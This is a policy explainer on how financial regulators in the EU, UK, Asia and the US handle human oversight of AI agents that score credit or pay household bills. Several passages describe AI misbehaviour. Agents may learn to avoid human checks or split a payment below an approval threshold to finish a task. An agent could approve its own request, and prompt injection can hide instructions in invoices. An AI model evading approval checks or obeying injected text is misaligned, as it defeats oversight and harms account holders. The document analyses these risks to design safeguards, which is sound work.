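Aoife must have these abilities, but Article 14 doesn't make her use them. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the article requires a human who can override the system but doesn't require one to be present. The software could refuse Ruth's application without Aoife ever opening it and still comply with Article 14, though the bank might breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 does require prior approval for one use, identifying people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act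 on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

Point (b) requires only that Aoife be able to remain aware that people rely too much on software, and she can be aware of that while doing it herself. A provider could hide the score until she has recorded her own view of the application, but the article doesn't require that.

### What the bank must do

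The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, here the bank. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who cannot change a refusal would not qualify. The bank must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell Ruth that it is using a high-risk system on her application.

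A bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty, but it still has a duty to assign competent overseers.

Article 26 sets no staffing level and leaves the bank free to organise its own resources. A regulator could argue that two officers for 200,000 loan applications a year lack the "necessary support", but could not cite a required number in the law.

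### Which account systems are high-risk

A use is high-risk under Annex III of the Act only if the annex lists it. Two of the listed uses concern household finances: evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain where the Commission would draw the boundaries. The guidelines will not be binding even when final. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected the final version by the end of 2026.

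| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scores applicants for an ordinary loan, mortgage, overdraft or higher card limit | Yes |
| Sets the interest rate, using a score from a separate system | No |
| Scores applicants only for travel loans, premium credit cards or margin trading | No, because the Commission does not consider these services essential |
| Decides whether to offer life or health insurance, or at what price | Yes |
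| Prices car or home insurance | No |
| Decides whether to pay a health insurance claim | No |
| Detects financial fraud | No |
| Chooses investments or checks that they suit the customer | No |
| Pays bills, moves savings or shops | No |

Some of these results are odd. Software that sets the price of Ruth's health insurance is high-risk, but software that denies her claim for an operation is not, even though the Financial Stability Board used approval of a health insurance claim as its example of a human in the loop. Fraud-detection software that closes her current account is not high-risk either.

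The European Commission classifies a system under the AI Act only by its purpose, so a credit-scoring system is high-risk even if a person makes every decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, that person's real involvement would take the decision outside Article 22. The AI Act does exempt systems that do only minor work in a high-risk area, such as sorting incoming documents. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a credit score is almost always a profile.

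The Commission would also treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A lender could not avoid the rules by having one agent collect payslips, another calculate what the applicant can afford, and a third write the refusal.

Under almost any reading, the list of high-risk systems does not include payment agents. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that reads invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also evaluates creditworthiness.

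### A household agent that also applies for credit

Suppose Ruth's own agent looks for the boiler loan and fills in applications to five lenders. The lenders' scoring systems are high-risk, but her agent probably isn't. The draft guidelines exclude software that helps people complete a credit application or tells them how an answer may affect their chances, as long as it takes no part in the lender's assessment. But if a lender uses the agent's own summary of her income and spending, with a risk rating attached, to make its decision, the agent is helping to evaluate her creditworthiness and the exclusion no longer applies.

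How the agent provider advertises its product may matter more than what Ruth does with it. According to the European Commission, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses, especially where they are feasible and easy to foresee. If Ruth lets out her spare room and asks the agent whether an applicant can afford the rent, she is asking it to evaluate someone's creditworthiness for access to housing, which is on the list of high-risk uses. An agent sold as able to handle "anything to do with money" could easily do this.

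Read literally, the draft would class the agent as a high-risk system, although the provider would have to meet the requirements only for credit checks, not for paying the electricity bill. The provider could avoid the classification by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in all its materials, and preferably by having the agent refuse them. A line in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed a landlord using the agent to check tenants. The Commission probably did not mean to treat every general assistant as a credit-scoring system, but the draft's wording could cover many of them.

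Even if her agent is high-risk, Ruth has no duty to watch it. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a person who uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer. Her agent provider must still design the credit-checking function so that people can oversee it. But Article 14(4) describes what the deployer's overseers must be able to do, and Ruth's household has no deployer. A court might decide that the agent provider is also the deployer because it runs the software on its own servers. Otherwise, Article 26 does not require anyone to watch the agent.

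### The duties start in December 2027

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

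Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so firms should not count on another extension. According to Nannini and colleagues, the standard on human oversight was still a working draft in early 2026, and the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on agents.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market by 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A lender could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without complying with Article 14. Agents built on language models change more often, and it is unclear which model updates would count as a significant change.

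### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, so Korean firms already have an oversight duty that European firms can put off until late 2027. The Act's rules for "high-impact" AI cover loan screening, among other uses. A firm that offers such a system must plan for its risks, explain its results as far as technically feasible, and have people manage and supervise it. The Korean law gives much less detail than Article 14 about what the supervisor must be able to do. Its penalties are also weaker, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. In the EU, a large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

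Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024, but it never took effect. It would have let people appeal when an automated system contributed to refusing them a loan, a home or insurance, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law still covers lending and insurance. Broadly, a person who receives an adverse decision can ask for an explanation and for a human to reconsider it, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Because the review is on request, the new law resembles the UK's data protection rules more than Article 14.

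Neither law singles out agents that pay bills or shop.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

Article 14 suits credit scoring because a score has no effect until somebody acts on it, and Aoife can disregard it. An agent's output is often the action itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without humans. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. After the giveaway, an overseer with the power to reverse the model's output could at most have asked the recipient to return the console.

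When a financial action needs review depends largely on whether it can be undone. If Ruth's agent accepts the boiler loan on poor terms, EU consumer credit law generally gives her 14 days to withdraw, so a review within that time can still correct the mistake. If the agent then sends the €6,000 to a fake heating engineer, only prior approval or a delay gives an overseer a chance to prevent the loss.

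Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could perhaps read this to mean that a high-risk agent must ask before it does anything irreversible, but other readings are possible, and no regulator can enforce this one before December 2027. If the duties apply only to the agent's high-risk purpose, as the draft guidelines suggest, the requirement to ask would not cover its ordinary payments.

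Good design also does not ensure that anyone watches the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can see that a bank assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether she could really step in. This is a fair criticism of Article 26, though perhaps too pessimistic. If the system logged when Aoife opened each file and how often she departed from the score, a supervisor could see that she had confirmed 400 refusals in an hour. The logs hold that information only if the provider chose to record it.

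Nannini and colleagues raise a problem specific to agents, which is that they may learn to avoid human checks that get in the way. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks. An agent's behaviour can also drift after release, and the paper concludes that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. On that view, a lender could not lawfully start using such an agent to assess borrowers after 2 December 2027, but a provider could still offer the same software to pay Ruth's bills.

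## Rules that let the firm decide when a human must approve

The AI Act's oversight duties don't cover software that pays bills, so a bank that offers customers such an agent must look to its financial supervisor for rules instead. Most supervisors take a similar approach, in which the firm decides, based on the risk, when the agent must stop and ask for approval, and makes a senior person accountable for that decision.

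### Sound Practice 10

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) gives the most detailed version in the tenth of its twelve sound practices for AI. It advises firms to match human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. In its June draft, the FSB treated oversight as meaningful only if reviewers have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An employee whose bonus depends on clearing payments quickly may have full authority to stop Ruth's $1,400 invoice but a good reason not to. The FSB therefore suggested rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions.

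The draft lists six forms of oversight. People can approve every decision, step in only when needed, set the limits within which the AI works, shut it down, or hear appeals from customers. In the sixth form, "AI-in-the-loop", software monitors the AI and alerts a person when something looks wrong. The FSB expects that firms may need it as they run more AI systems. Its weakness is that the person sees only what the software passes on, which was part of the problem at Citigroup in 2022.

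A firm can switch between these forms, and the FSB suggests deciding in advance what should prompt a switch. For example, if a bill-paying agent's error rate doubled, the bank could go from spot-checking payments to approving each one until it found the cause.

The draft is more specific about agents that move customers' money:

- A human approves any transaction above a certain value, or two people do (dual authorisation).
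- The agent has no direct access to payment systems. It prepares the payment, and a person executes it.
- The firm keeps an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

The FSB does not specify the value above which a human must approve a payment. A bank could set it at $10,000 and still follow the draft, but its agent could then send $1,400 of Ruth's money to a fraudster without asking anyone. Having a person execute each payment would catch more, but it suits a company's treasury better than a household. If 100,000 households each make ten payments a month, and an employee takes ten seconds to release each one, the bank needs about 20 people doing this full time.

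The FSB also suggests looking for rubber-stamping by investigating reviewers who always approve what the agent recommends. This is difficult because a careful reviewer may also have nothing to reject. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, a perfectly attentive reviewer who reads 500 of them will find no errors about 61 percent of the time, and her record will look the same as that of a colleague who never reads any. To tell the two reviewers apart, the firm would need to slip in some payments that it knows are wrong.

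Other suggestions cover monitoring and record-keeping. The staff who monitor an agent after release should not be the ones who built it. Each agent should have its own identifier, and the firm should record the agent's reasoning at each decision point, along with the tools and data it used. Someone investigating the $1,400 payment could then see whether the agent compared the invoice with earlier bills.

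### What changed between June and October

The final text of 15 October is firmer about agents than the FSB was in June, when it listed approval "at appropriate checkpoints" as one of about a dozen steps. It says that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers and that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. According to CNA, the FSB made the change because of comments on the draft, growing interest among financial firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. A firm that follows the final text has to be able to state its conditions before the agent runs, not just promise to involve people where appropriate.

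The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A clerk with a $500 spending limit understands that she shouldn't place three $480 orders for the same desk, but an agent may work around the limit that way. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Rules on when a human must approve may therefore no longer suit the same agent a few months later.

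The FSB's sound practices do not bind firms, but Skadden expected them to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), which is how most FSB documents come to affect firms.

### A named manager in Britain

The UK has the most developed system for making one person answer for such choices. Under its Senior Managers Regime, a regulator must approve anyone taking a top job at a bank, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine her personally, but only if it shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager who chose a sensible trigger, tested it and looked at the results would not be liable just because Ruth lost $1,400.

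A case from before AI agents shows what reasonable steps can involve. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance from the supplier that the supplier was ready to run the platform.

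Managers who buy agents from outside vendors could easily make the same mistake. In the Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026, 81 percent of firms relied on vendors' assurances and contract terms for their most important third-party AI systems, according to Legal 500. Only 24 percent said they understood such systems in depth, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

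National Law Review reports that, in its October observations, the FCA found some firms had released AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so when problems appeared there was no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision. Other firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to say who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. It also predicts that the FCA will demand more as firms give their AI more autonomy.

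One of the FCA's examples of good practice uses a trigger unrelated to money. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm whose chatbot uses a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable, and flags those customers for help from a human adviser. Similarly, if Ruth's salary stopped arriving, a bill-paying agent might check with her in April before making a $200 payment that was routine in February.

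The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of the regulator's existing powers over AI. The FCA is not asking for more powers in this area.

### Singapore, Hong Kong and the United States

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk, including risk from agents, in November 2025. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI, and each firm would keep a list of its AI systems. The firm would grade each system by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and apply stronger controls, including human oversight, to systems with higher grades. The firm would therefore largely decide where people are needed. A Singapore paper of July 2026 discussed runtime safeguards, which check an agent's actions while it is working.

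Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which promotes and regulates the digital sector, comes closer to naming the triggers in its voluntary, cross-industry framework for agents from January 2026. The framework suggests human approval when an agent behaves unusually or when an action is high-stakes or irreversible, and it counts payments as irreversible. Since the kind of action matters and not only its size, even a $5 payment would qualify on a plain reading.

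In Hong Kong, how much the firm can decide depends on the regulator. The Securities and Futures Commission requires staff to check a language model's investment advice, which leaves the firm little discretion. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, asked them in August 2024 to keep a human in control of customer-facing generative AI while the technology was at an early stage. It also asked banks to let customers opt out or ask for a person where practicable.

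American bank supervisors have usually treated such software as a source of model risk, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. Their 2011 guidance relied on "effective challenge", in which informed people with no stake in a model criticise it and have enough influence to get it changed. They do this before release and at intervals afterwards, so nobody has to approve individual payments. The agencies replaced this guidance in April 2026, and the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. A US bank that offers Ruth an agent still has a general duty to operate safely, but the revised guidance will not help it decide when the agent should ask her.

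### China, India and Japan

China's 2018 rules on asset management require a firm to intervene manually, and to adjust or stop its AI business, only if flaws in its algorithms cause investors to move as a herd or threaten the stability of the market. The firm must also report the main parameters of its models. The intervention rule would not help someone in Ruth's position, because one household's mistake never threatens a market.

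A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India recommended in August 2025 that boards approve a policy on AI, with human oversight of autonomous systems in medium- and high-risk uses. The firm would work out the details. For recurring payments, however, the Reserve Bank itself sets the threshold for human approval, and an agent that pays through a recurring mandate has to follow it.

Japan's Financial Services Agency relies on existing law. In its March 2025 discussion paper on AI, the agency gave as much attention to the risk that financial firms would be too timid to use AI as to the risks of using it.

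### What firms let agents do

The survey in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) is the best evidence of how firms have used this freedom. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80 percent had deployed agents and another 14 percent planned to within a year.

| What the agents do | Share of firms | Roughly how many of the 105 |
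|---|---|---|
| Support a human's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% | 2 |

Nearly half the firms have an agent that acts within predefined rules and doesn't normally need a person to approve each action. These firms have in effect given their agents standing authority, so how much human control remains depends on how well they wrote the rules. The 2 percent figure therefore makes firms look more cautious than they are.

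Few of those actions involve customers' money. At most 9 percent of firms were using agents, or expected to within the next year, to start payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers. According to 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades.

DIGIT reports that 94 percent of the firms had a company-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only about half reported continuous monitoring and about half periodic reviews. A bank that doesn't monitor its agent will not find out that it has set the trigger for human approval in the wrong place.

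The figures come from the firms themselves and don't represent the whole sector. Other surveys suggest that firms are less cautious. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy. The gap between 2 and 93 percent is probably mostly due to different definitions of autonomy. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders, which found that 42 percent of banks had no defined kill switch for models that cross preset limits and that 92 percent had at least one large language model outside their formal governance. SAS, which co-sponsored the survey, sells software for governing AI and had an interest in alarming results. The 92 percent figure still matters here because a trigger policy cannot cover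 an agent that the firm has not listed.

### A trigger policy, and how to get round it

Suppose Ruth's bank launches a bill-paying agent with one rule, that it must ask her before any payment above $500. The agent asks her about the $1,400 invoice, and she refuses the payment.

The fraudster then sends three invoices for $480, $470 and $450. Each is below the threshold, so the agent pays all three, and Ruth loses the same $1,400 without being asked to approve any of them. Raising or lowering the threshold only changes the number of invoices he needs.

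The agent could also split the payment when no fraudster is involved. Suppose Ruth has told it to get a $1,400 repair bill paid, she isn't answering her phone, and the builder accepts instalments. The agent can then finish the task without her approval by making three smaller payments. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks could learn to do this without anything a person would call an intention to deceive.

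Regulators met this problem long before agents. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they have to add together a customer's transactions on the same day, because people used to split their deposits. Splitting them to avoid the report is a crime. The EU's exemption for low-value payments also has a cumulative limit. The bank can do the same by adding up what the agent pays, but each rule it adds leaves another way round:

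| The agent must ask before | What this stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment above $500 | The single $1,400 invoice | Three invoices for less than $500 |
| Paying one payee more than $500 in 30 days | The second and third invoices | Three invoices from three different payees |
| The first payment to any new bank details | All three, if Ruth reads the request | A wrong bill from a company she already pays |
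| Paying a known payee over 1.5 times its usual bill | A misplaced decimal point | A bill that rises 10 percent every month |

The third rule has to refer to bank details rather than names, or a fraudster could send an invoice in the electricity company's name with his own account number. Under the second rule, Ruth's phone should show the earlier $480 along with the new $470 request. If she sees only the new request, she may approve it for the same reason that the agent paid the first invoice.

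The rules also need exceptions. Rent of $900 would trigger the first two every month, and after a while Ruth would approve it without looking. The bank could exempt payees whose bills hardly change, leaving the fourth rule to catch a sudden jump. With those exceptions, Ruth might get one or two requests a month instead of ten.

No rule about a single household will catch a fraudster who takes $190 from each of 10,000 customers, or $1.9 million in all, if some of them approve a small bill from a plausible name. The bank needs its own trigger for that. If 20 customers' agents try to pay the same new account in one day, the bank holds all the payments and an employee looks at the account, without needing to know what any of the customers asked for.

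Somebody also has to control changes to the limits, since a limit that staff loosen for a good reason can easily stay loose, as one did at Citigroup. Ruth's bank could let only a named manager raise a limit, give every increase an expiry date, and retest the whole policy whenever the agent gets a new model or tool. The test should include large payments split into smaller ones, because a policy that catches single large payments may miss them.

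### The case against fixed triggers

Many financial firms like deciding for themselves when a human must approve an agent's actions. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants at its meetings in late 2025 said that the British supervisor's principles gave them enough room to innovate, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Several thought that agents made it harder to rely on a human in the loop, and that firms should put more effort into testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do.

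The arguments for letting the firm decide are good. A $500 payment matters to Ruth but is trivial for a company that pays 300 invoices a day, so one threshold cannot suit both. If the threshold is published, fraudsters also know to ask for $499. Rules go out of date, which was the CFTC's reason for dropping its list of trading controls in 2020. Banks have always let staff spend within limits that legislators did not set. Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made a similar point in November. He argued that both delegation and the risk that a delegate will pursue something other than what was asked are much older than AI. Legal 500 reports that he did not call for new regulations.

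These arguments are strong against a regulator choosing the number but much weaker against it requiring a trigger. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading already require firms to limit the price, value and repetition of orders but let them set the figures. A regulator could likewise require bill-paying agents to have a trigger for new bank details and a cumulative limit, and require firms to review both after every major update. Some in the industry seem open to this for riskier systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members of an expert workshop accepting that predefined circuit breakers may be appropriate for such systems. India's experience shows that even a number fixed by the regulator can work if the regulator is willing to change it.

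The firm's incentives are the main reason not to leave everything to it. A low threshold costs the bank money, because approval requests annoy customers and some will give up on the agent. A high threshold costs it little if its terms treat every payment by the agent as authorised, since Ruth then bears the loss. Senior managers' accountability can correct this only if the regulator learns that the threshold was too high. The FCA has said that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses, which should help with a fault like Knight Capital's. It will help less with Ruth's first $480, because that payment broke none of the bank's own rules, so the bank may never count it as a failure.

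## Agents that the customer brings to the bank

Ruth's bank can set approval triggers for its own bill-paying agent because the bank runs the software. If she instead gives her banking password to a technology company's agent, those triggers don't apply, and she is the only human overseer. She has the authority to stop the agent but little information about what it is doing.

Most oversight rules assume a firm chose the software, and US law has no general equivalent of strong customer authentication. When Muse and its rivals reached American customers in the autumn of 2026, banks wrote their own rules.

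### What the banks did

JPMorgan Chase announced its policy on an earnings call on 13 October. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said outside agents were too risky for clients and the bank. A spokeswoman confirmed that the bank does not let third parties log in with customers' credentials, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Other large firms announced restrictions within a week, and National Law Review (2026) compares most of them.

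| Firm | Outside agent using the customer's login | What the firm allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Prohibited | Agents can read balances through a connector such as Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts |
| Citigroup | Prohibited | Limited read-only access through certain open banking providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked when the firm detects it | Connections that let agents read data but not move money |
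| Bank of America | Restricted until the bank settles who is liable | A human to approve money leaving the account |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk | The bank can limit or end an agent's access at any time |

A ban doesn't stop customers from sharing their passwords, so the banks also wrote terms for those who ignore the ban. JPMorgan's new agreement treats the agent's instructions as the customer's own. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* gives its effective date as 27 October, but National Law Review gives 1 January 2027. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citigroup made customers responsible for whatever their outside agents do, and that Citizens and PNC followed. Citigroup's customers take on no extra liability when they use the bank's own AI tools.

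Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) told customers that they did not need to do anything, and that the new terms would apply if they kept using the service after 24 November.

Some firms have been more open to these agents. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks as saying that American Express is an authorised connection in Muse and that users can limit or revoke it. Sacks wants banks to support agents that customers direct, starting with read-only access.

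### Security and cheap deposits

The security argument is sound. Sharing a password is risky, and criminals can imitate a legitimate agent. They can also hide text in an invoice or web page that the agent treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

Nobody knows how often this happens. Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week. That is a small number for a broker with tens of millions of accounts, but Schwab can count only the agents it recognises. Axios reported in late October, according to Blaze Media, that banks had found traces of agents in customers' accounts. Many had valid logins that customers appeared to have given them, while others seemed to have entered without permission.

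The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, estimated that paying 3 percent on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). The economist warned that agents could automatically move household cash to better-paying accounts, as Ruth's agent does every month.

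JPMorgan is piloting Smart Cash, its own tool for moving customers' spare cash, but has set no date for letting outside agents do the same, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). An earlier dispute suggests that the block on outside agents could end in a commercial deal. In 2025 JPMorgan objected to the volume of data requests from Plaid and other connectors, and found that only 13 percent came from customers making transactions. The dispute ended when Plaid agreed to pay for access, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*.

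A bank that cared only about security would presumably build a safe way for outside agents to make payments, with a separate login and a spending cap for each agent. A bank that mainly wanted to keep deposits would offer read-only access indefinitely. It is too early to tell which the large banks will do.

### Bank of America's rule about money leaving

Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that a human should still approve money leaving an account. Albu reports that the bank is also working with agent providers so that customers can trace funds that an agent has moved. Presumably the human is the customer, since the bank's staff could not approve every household's payments.

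This is close to strong customer authentication in Europe, but it is the bank's own rule. No American statute requires it, and the bank can change it at any time. Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to Albu, but that does not give Ruth a right to be asked before her money moves.

The choice of trigger also suits the bank. Ruth's monthly transfer to savings at another bank would need her approval because the money leaves Bank of America, even though she still owns it. If the agent moved the same $1,800 into a Bank of America savings account, perhaps at a much lower rate, the rule as stated would not require her approval. A trigger designed only to protect Ruth from fraud would depend on who owns the receiving account, not on which bank holds it.

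Bank of America would also have to get the approval request to Ruth without the agent intercepting it. If the agent can open her banking app and press "Approve", it can approve its own request. The bank would need to send the request to a device that the agent cannot operate, such as a phone that requires her fingerprint. Even then, she might approve it without reading it.

### Who bears the loss under Regulation E

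In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, limit consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers out of their bank accounts. A consumer who reports a stolen password within two business days of learning about the theft loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, and there may be no limit for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer.

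These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers, which by definition exclude transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" the means of access. The official commentary to the rule gives the example of a consumer who lends her card to a family member or co-worker. If that person takes more than she allowed, she is fully liable unless she has already told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

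The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, argues that the usual limits on customers' liability may not apply when agents are involved. Its members would save money under this reading of the rule, but it is also the most natural one, because an agent that pays a fraudulent invoice resembles a co-worker who exceeds the authority a customer gave him.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
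|---|---|
| Ruth gives the agent her password, and it pays the fraudulent $1,400 invoice | Ruth |
| It pays the invoice after she told the bank that the agent no longer has permission | The bank |
| A thief steals her password from the agent provider and sends himself $1,400 | The bank, apart from $50 if she reports it promptly |
| The bank's own agent pays the invoice | Unsettled, but Ruth has a much better claim against the bank |

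Prompt injection falls between the first and third cases. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an email, and Ruth's agent obeys it by sending him $1,400. The bank can argue that the agent made the transfer and that Ruth gave it access. Her lawyer can argue that the fraudster initiated the transfer and that she never gave him anything. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access through fraud, but that rule was written for people who trick a customer out of her card or password, not people who trick her software.

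The banks' terms cannot settle this in their favour, because the Act bars any agreement from waiving a right it gives the consumer, though an agreement may give her more protection. A term that deems every agent payment "authorized" therefore adds little where Regulation E already puts the loss on Ruth, and has no effect where the regulation puts it on the bank. TechRadar reports that Citigroup's terms put customers at fault even if somebody hacks their agent. That term almost certainly fails if the hacker steals the password and logs in himself.

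A ban on sharing passwords doesn't shift the loss to the customer either. The commentary does not let a bank increase a consumer's liability because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. So if Ruth breaks JPMorgan's rule and a thief later gets the password from her agent provider, she has broken her contract, but the $50 limit on her liability still applies. In court, the bank would also have to prove that the transfer was authorised. That could be difficult, since its records look the same whether Ruth, her agent or a thief logged in.

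The customer can best protect herself by telling the bank as soon as she stops trusting the agent, because the bank then bears the loss on the agent's later transfers. National Law Review advises banks to prepare for such calls by recording the agent's name and provider, and by being able to replace the customer's credentials on request. Chase began rolling out its Data Security Center in September and says it lets customers see and unlink the apps connected to their accounts. The center would probably not list an agent that logs in with the customer's password, because the bank mistakes that agent for the customer.

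Ruth may also have a claim against the agent provider. Regulation E's definition of "financial institution" includes a company that holds no accounts but issues a means of access and agrees to provide electronic transfers. An agent provider that gives Ruth a login for moving money might meet this definition, and would then have to investigate her complaints and correct errors. No court or regulator seems to have decided whether the definition covers agent providers. Some providers offer protection voluntarily. Cybernews reports that Muse comes with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for problems such as damage, loss and price drops, though this appears to apply to purchases and might not cover a false invoice.

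### Open banking and Section 1033

Much of this risk would disappear if the agent didn't need Ruth's password. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their own account data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to put this right into practice. The rule would have required banks to share the data through a dedicated interface, free of charge, with companies the customer authorised. The authorisation would have lasted up to a year, after which the company would have had to ask the customer again.

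Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement. The largest banks' compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The Bureau began reconsidering the rule in August 2025 and a year later sent a new proposal to the White House for review. As of early November 2026, the Bureau had not published the proposal, according to National Law Review.

The open issues include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a consumer's representative. The statute defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for an individual, but Congress wrote that definition in 2010 and meant people and companies. If the Bureau reads the definition to cover an agent provider, Ruth's agent could claim her data almost as if she were asking for it herself. If the Bureau limits it to people with formal legal duties, such as trustees, the provider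 might have no right to the data.

Even the 2024 rule would not have required the bank to let the agent pay a bill through its interface. It required banks to share the account details needed to start a payment, but not to carry out a payment on an agent's instruction.

### Senator Warner's draft

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a proposal on 29 June 2026 that would go much further. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would give people a right to use an agent of their choice and give the agent legal duties to them. Warner's office published the text with the bill number left blank, and it was still a discussion draft in mid-July. At that time Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, called it the first draft federal law to deal with the power of such agents.

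The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, would enforce it.

| Clause | What it would require | What it could mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation, 3(a) and (b) | Platforms with over 50 million US customers must let a user's agent act on the same terms as the user | A very large bank could not simply ban her agent |
| Revocation, 3(c) | The FTC must ensure that users can easily withdraw permission | She could cut the agent off without changing her password |
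| Registration, 3(d) and (e) | Agent providers must register with the FTC, which can remove those that break the rules | Her provider would have a regulator |
| Loyalty, 3(g) | The agent may not benefit at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations | It could not choose a worse savings account to earn a commission |
| Prudence, 3(g) | The agent must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person | It should notice a bill ten times the usual size |
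| Records, 3(g) | The agent must record its actions in real time and show them to the user on request | She could find out what it did with the invoice |
| Onward delegation, 3(g) | The agent may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission | It could not hand the gym dispute to someone else's software |
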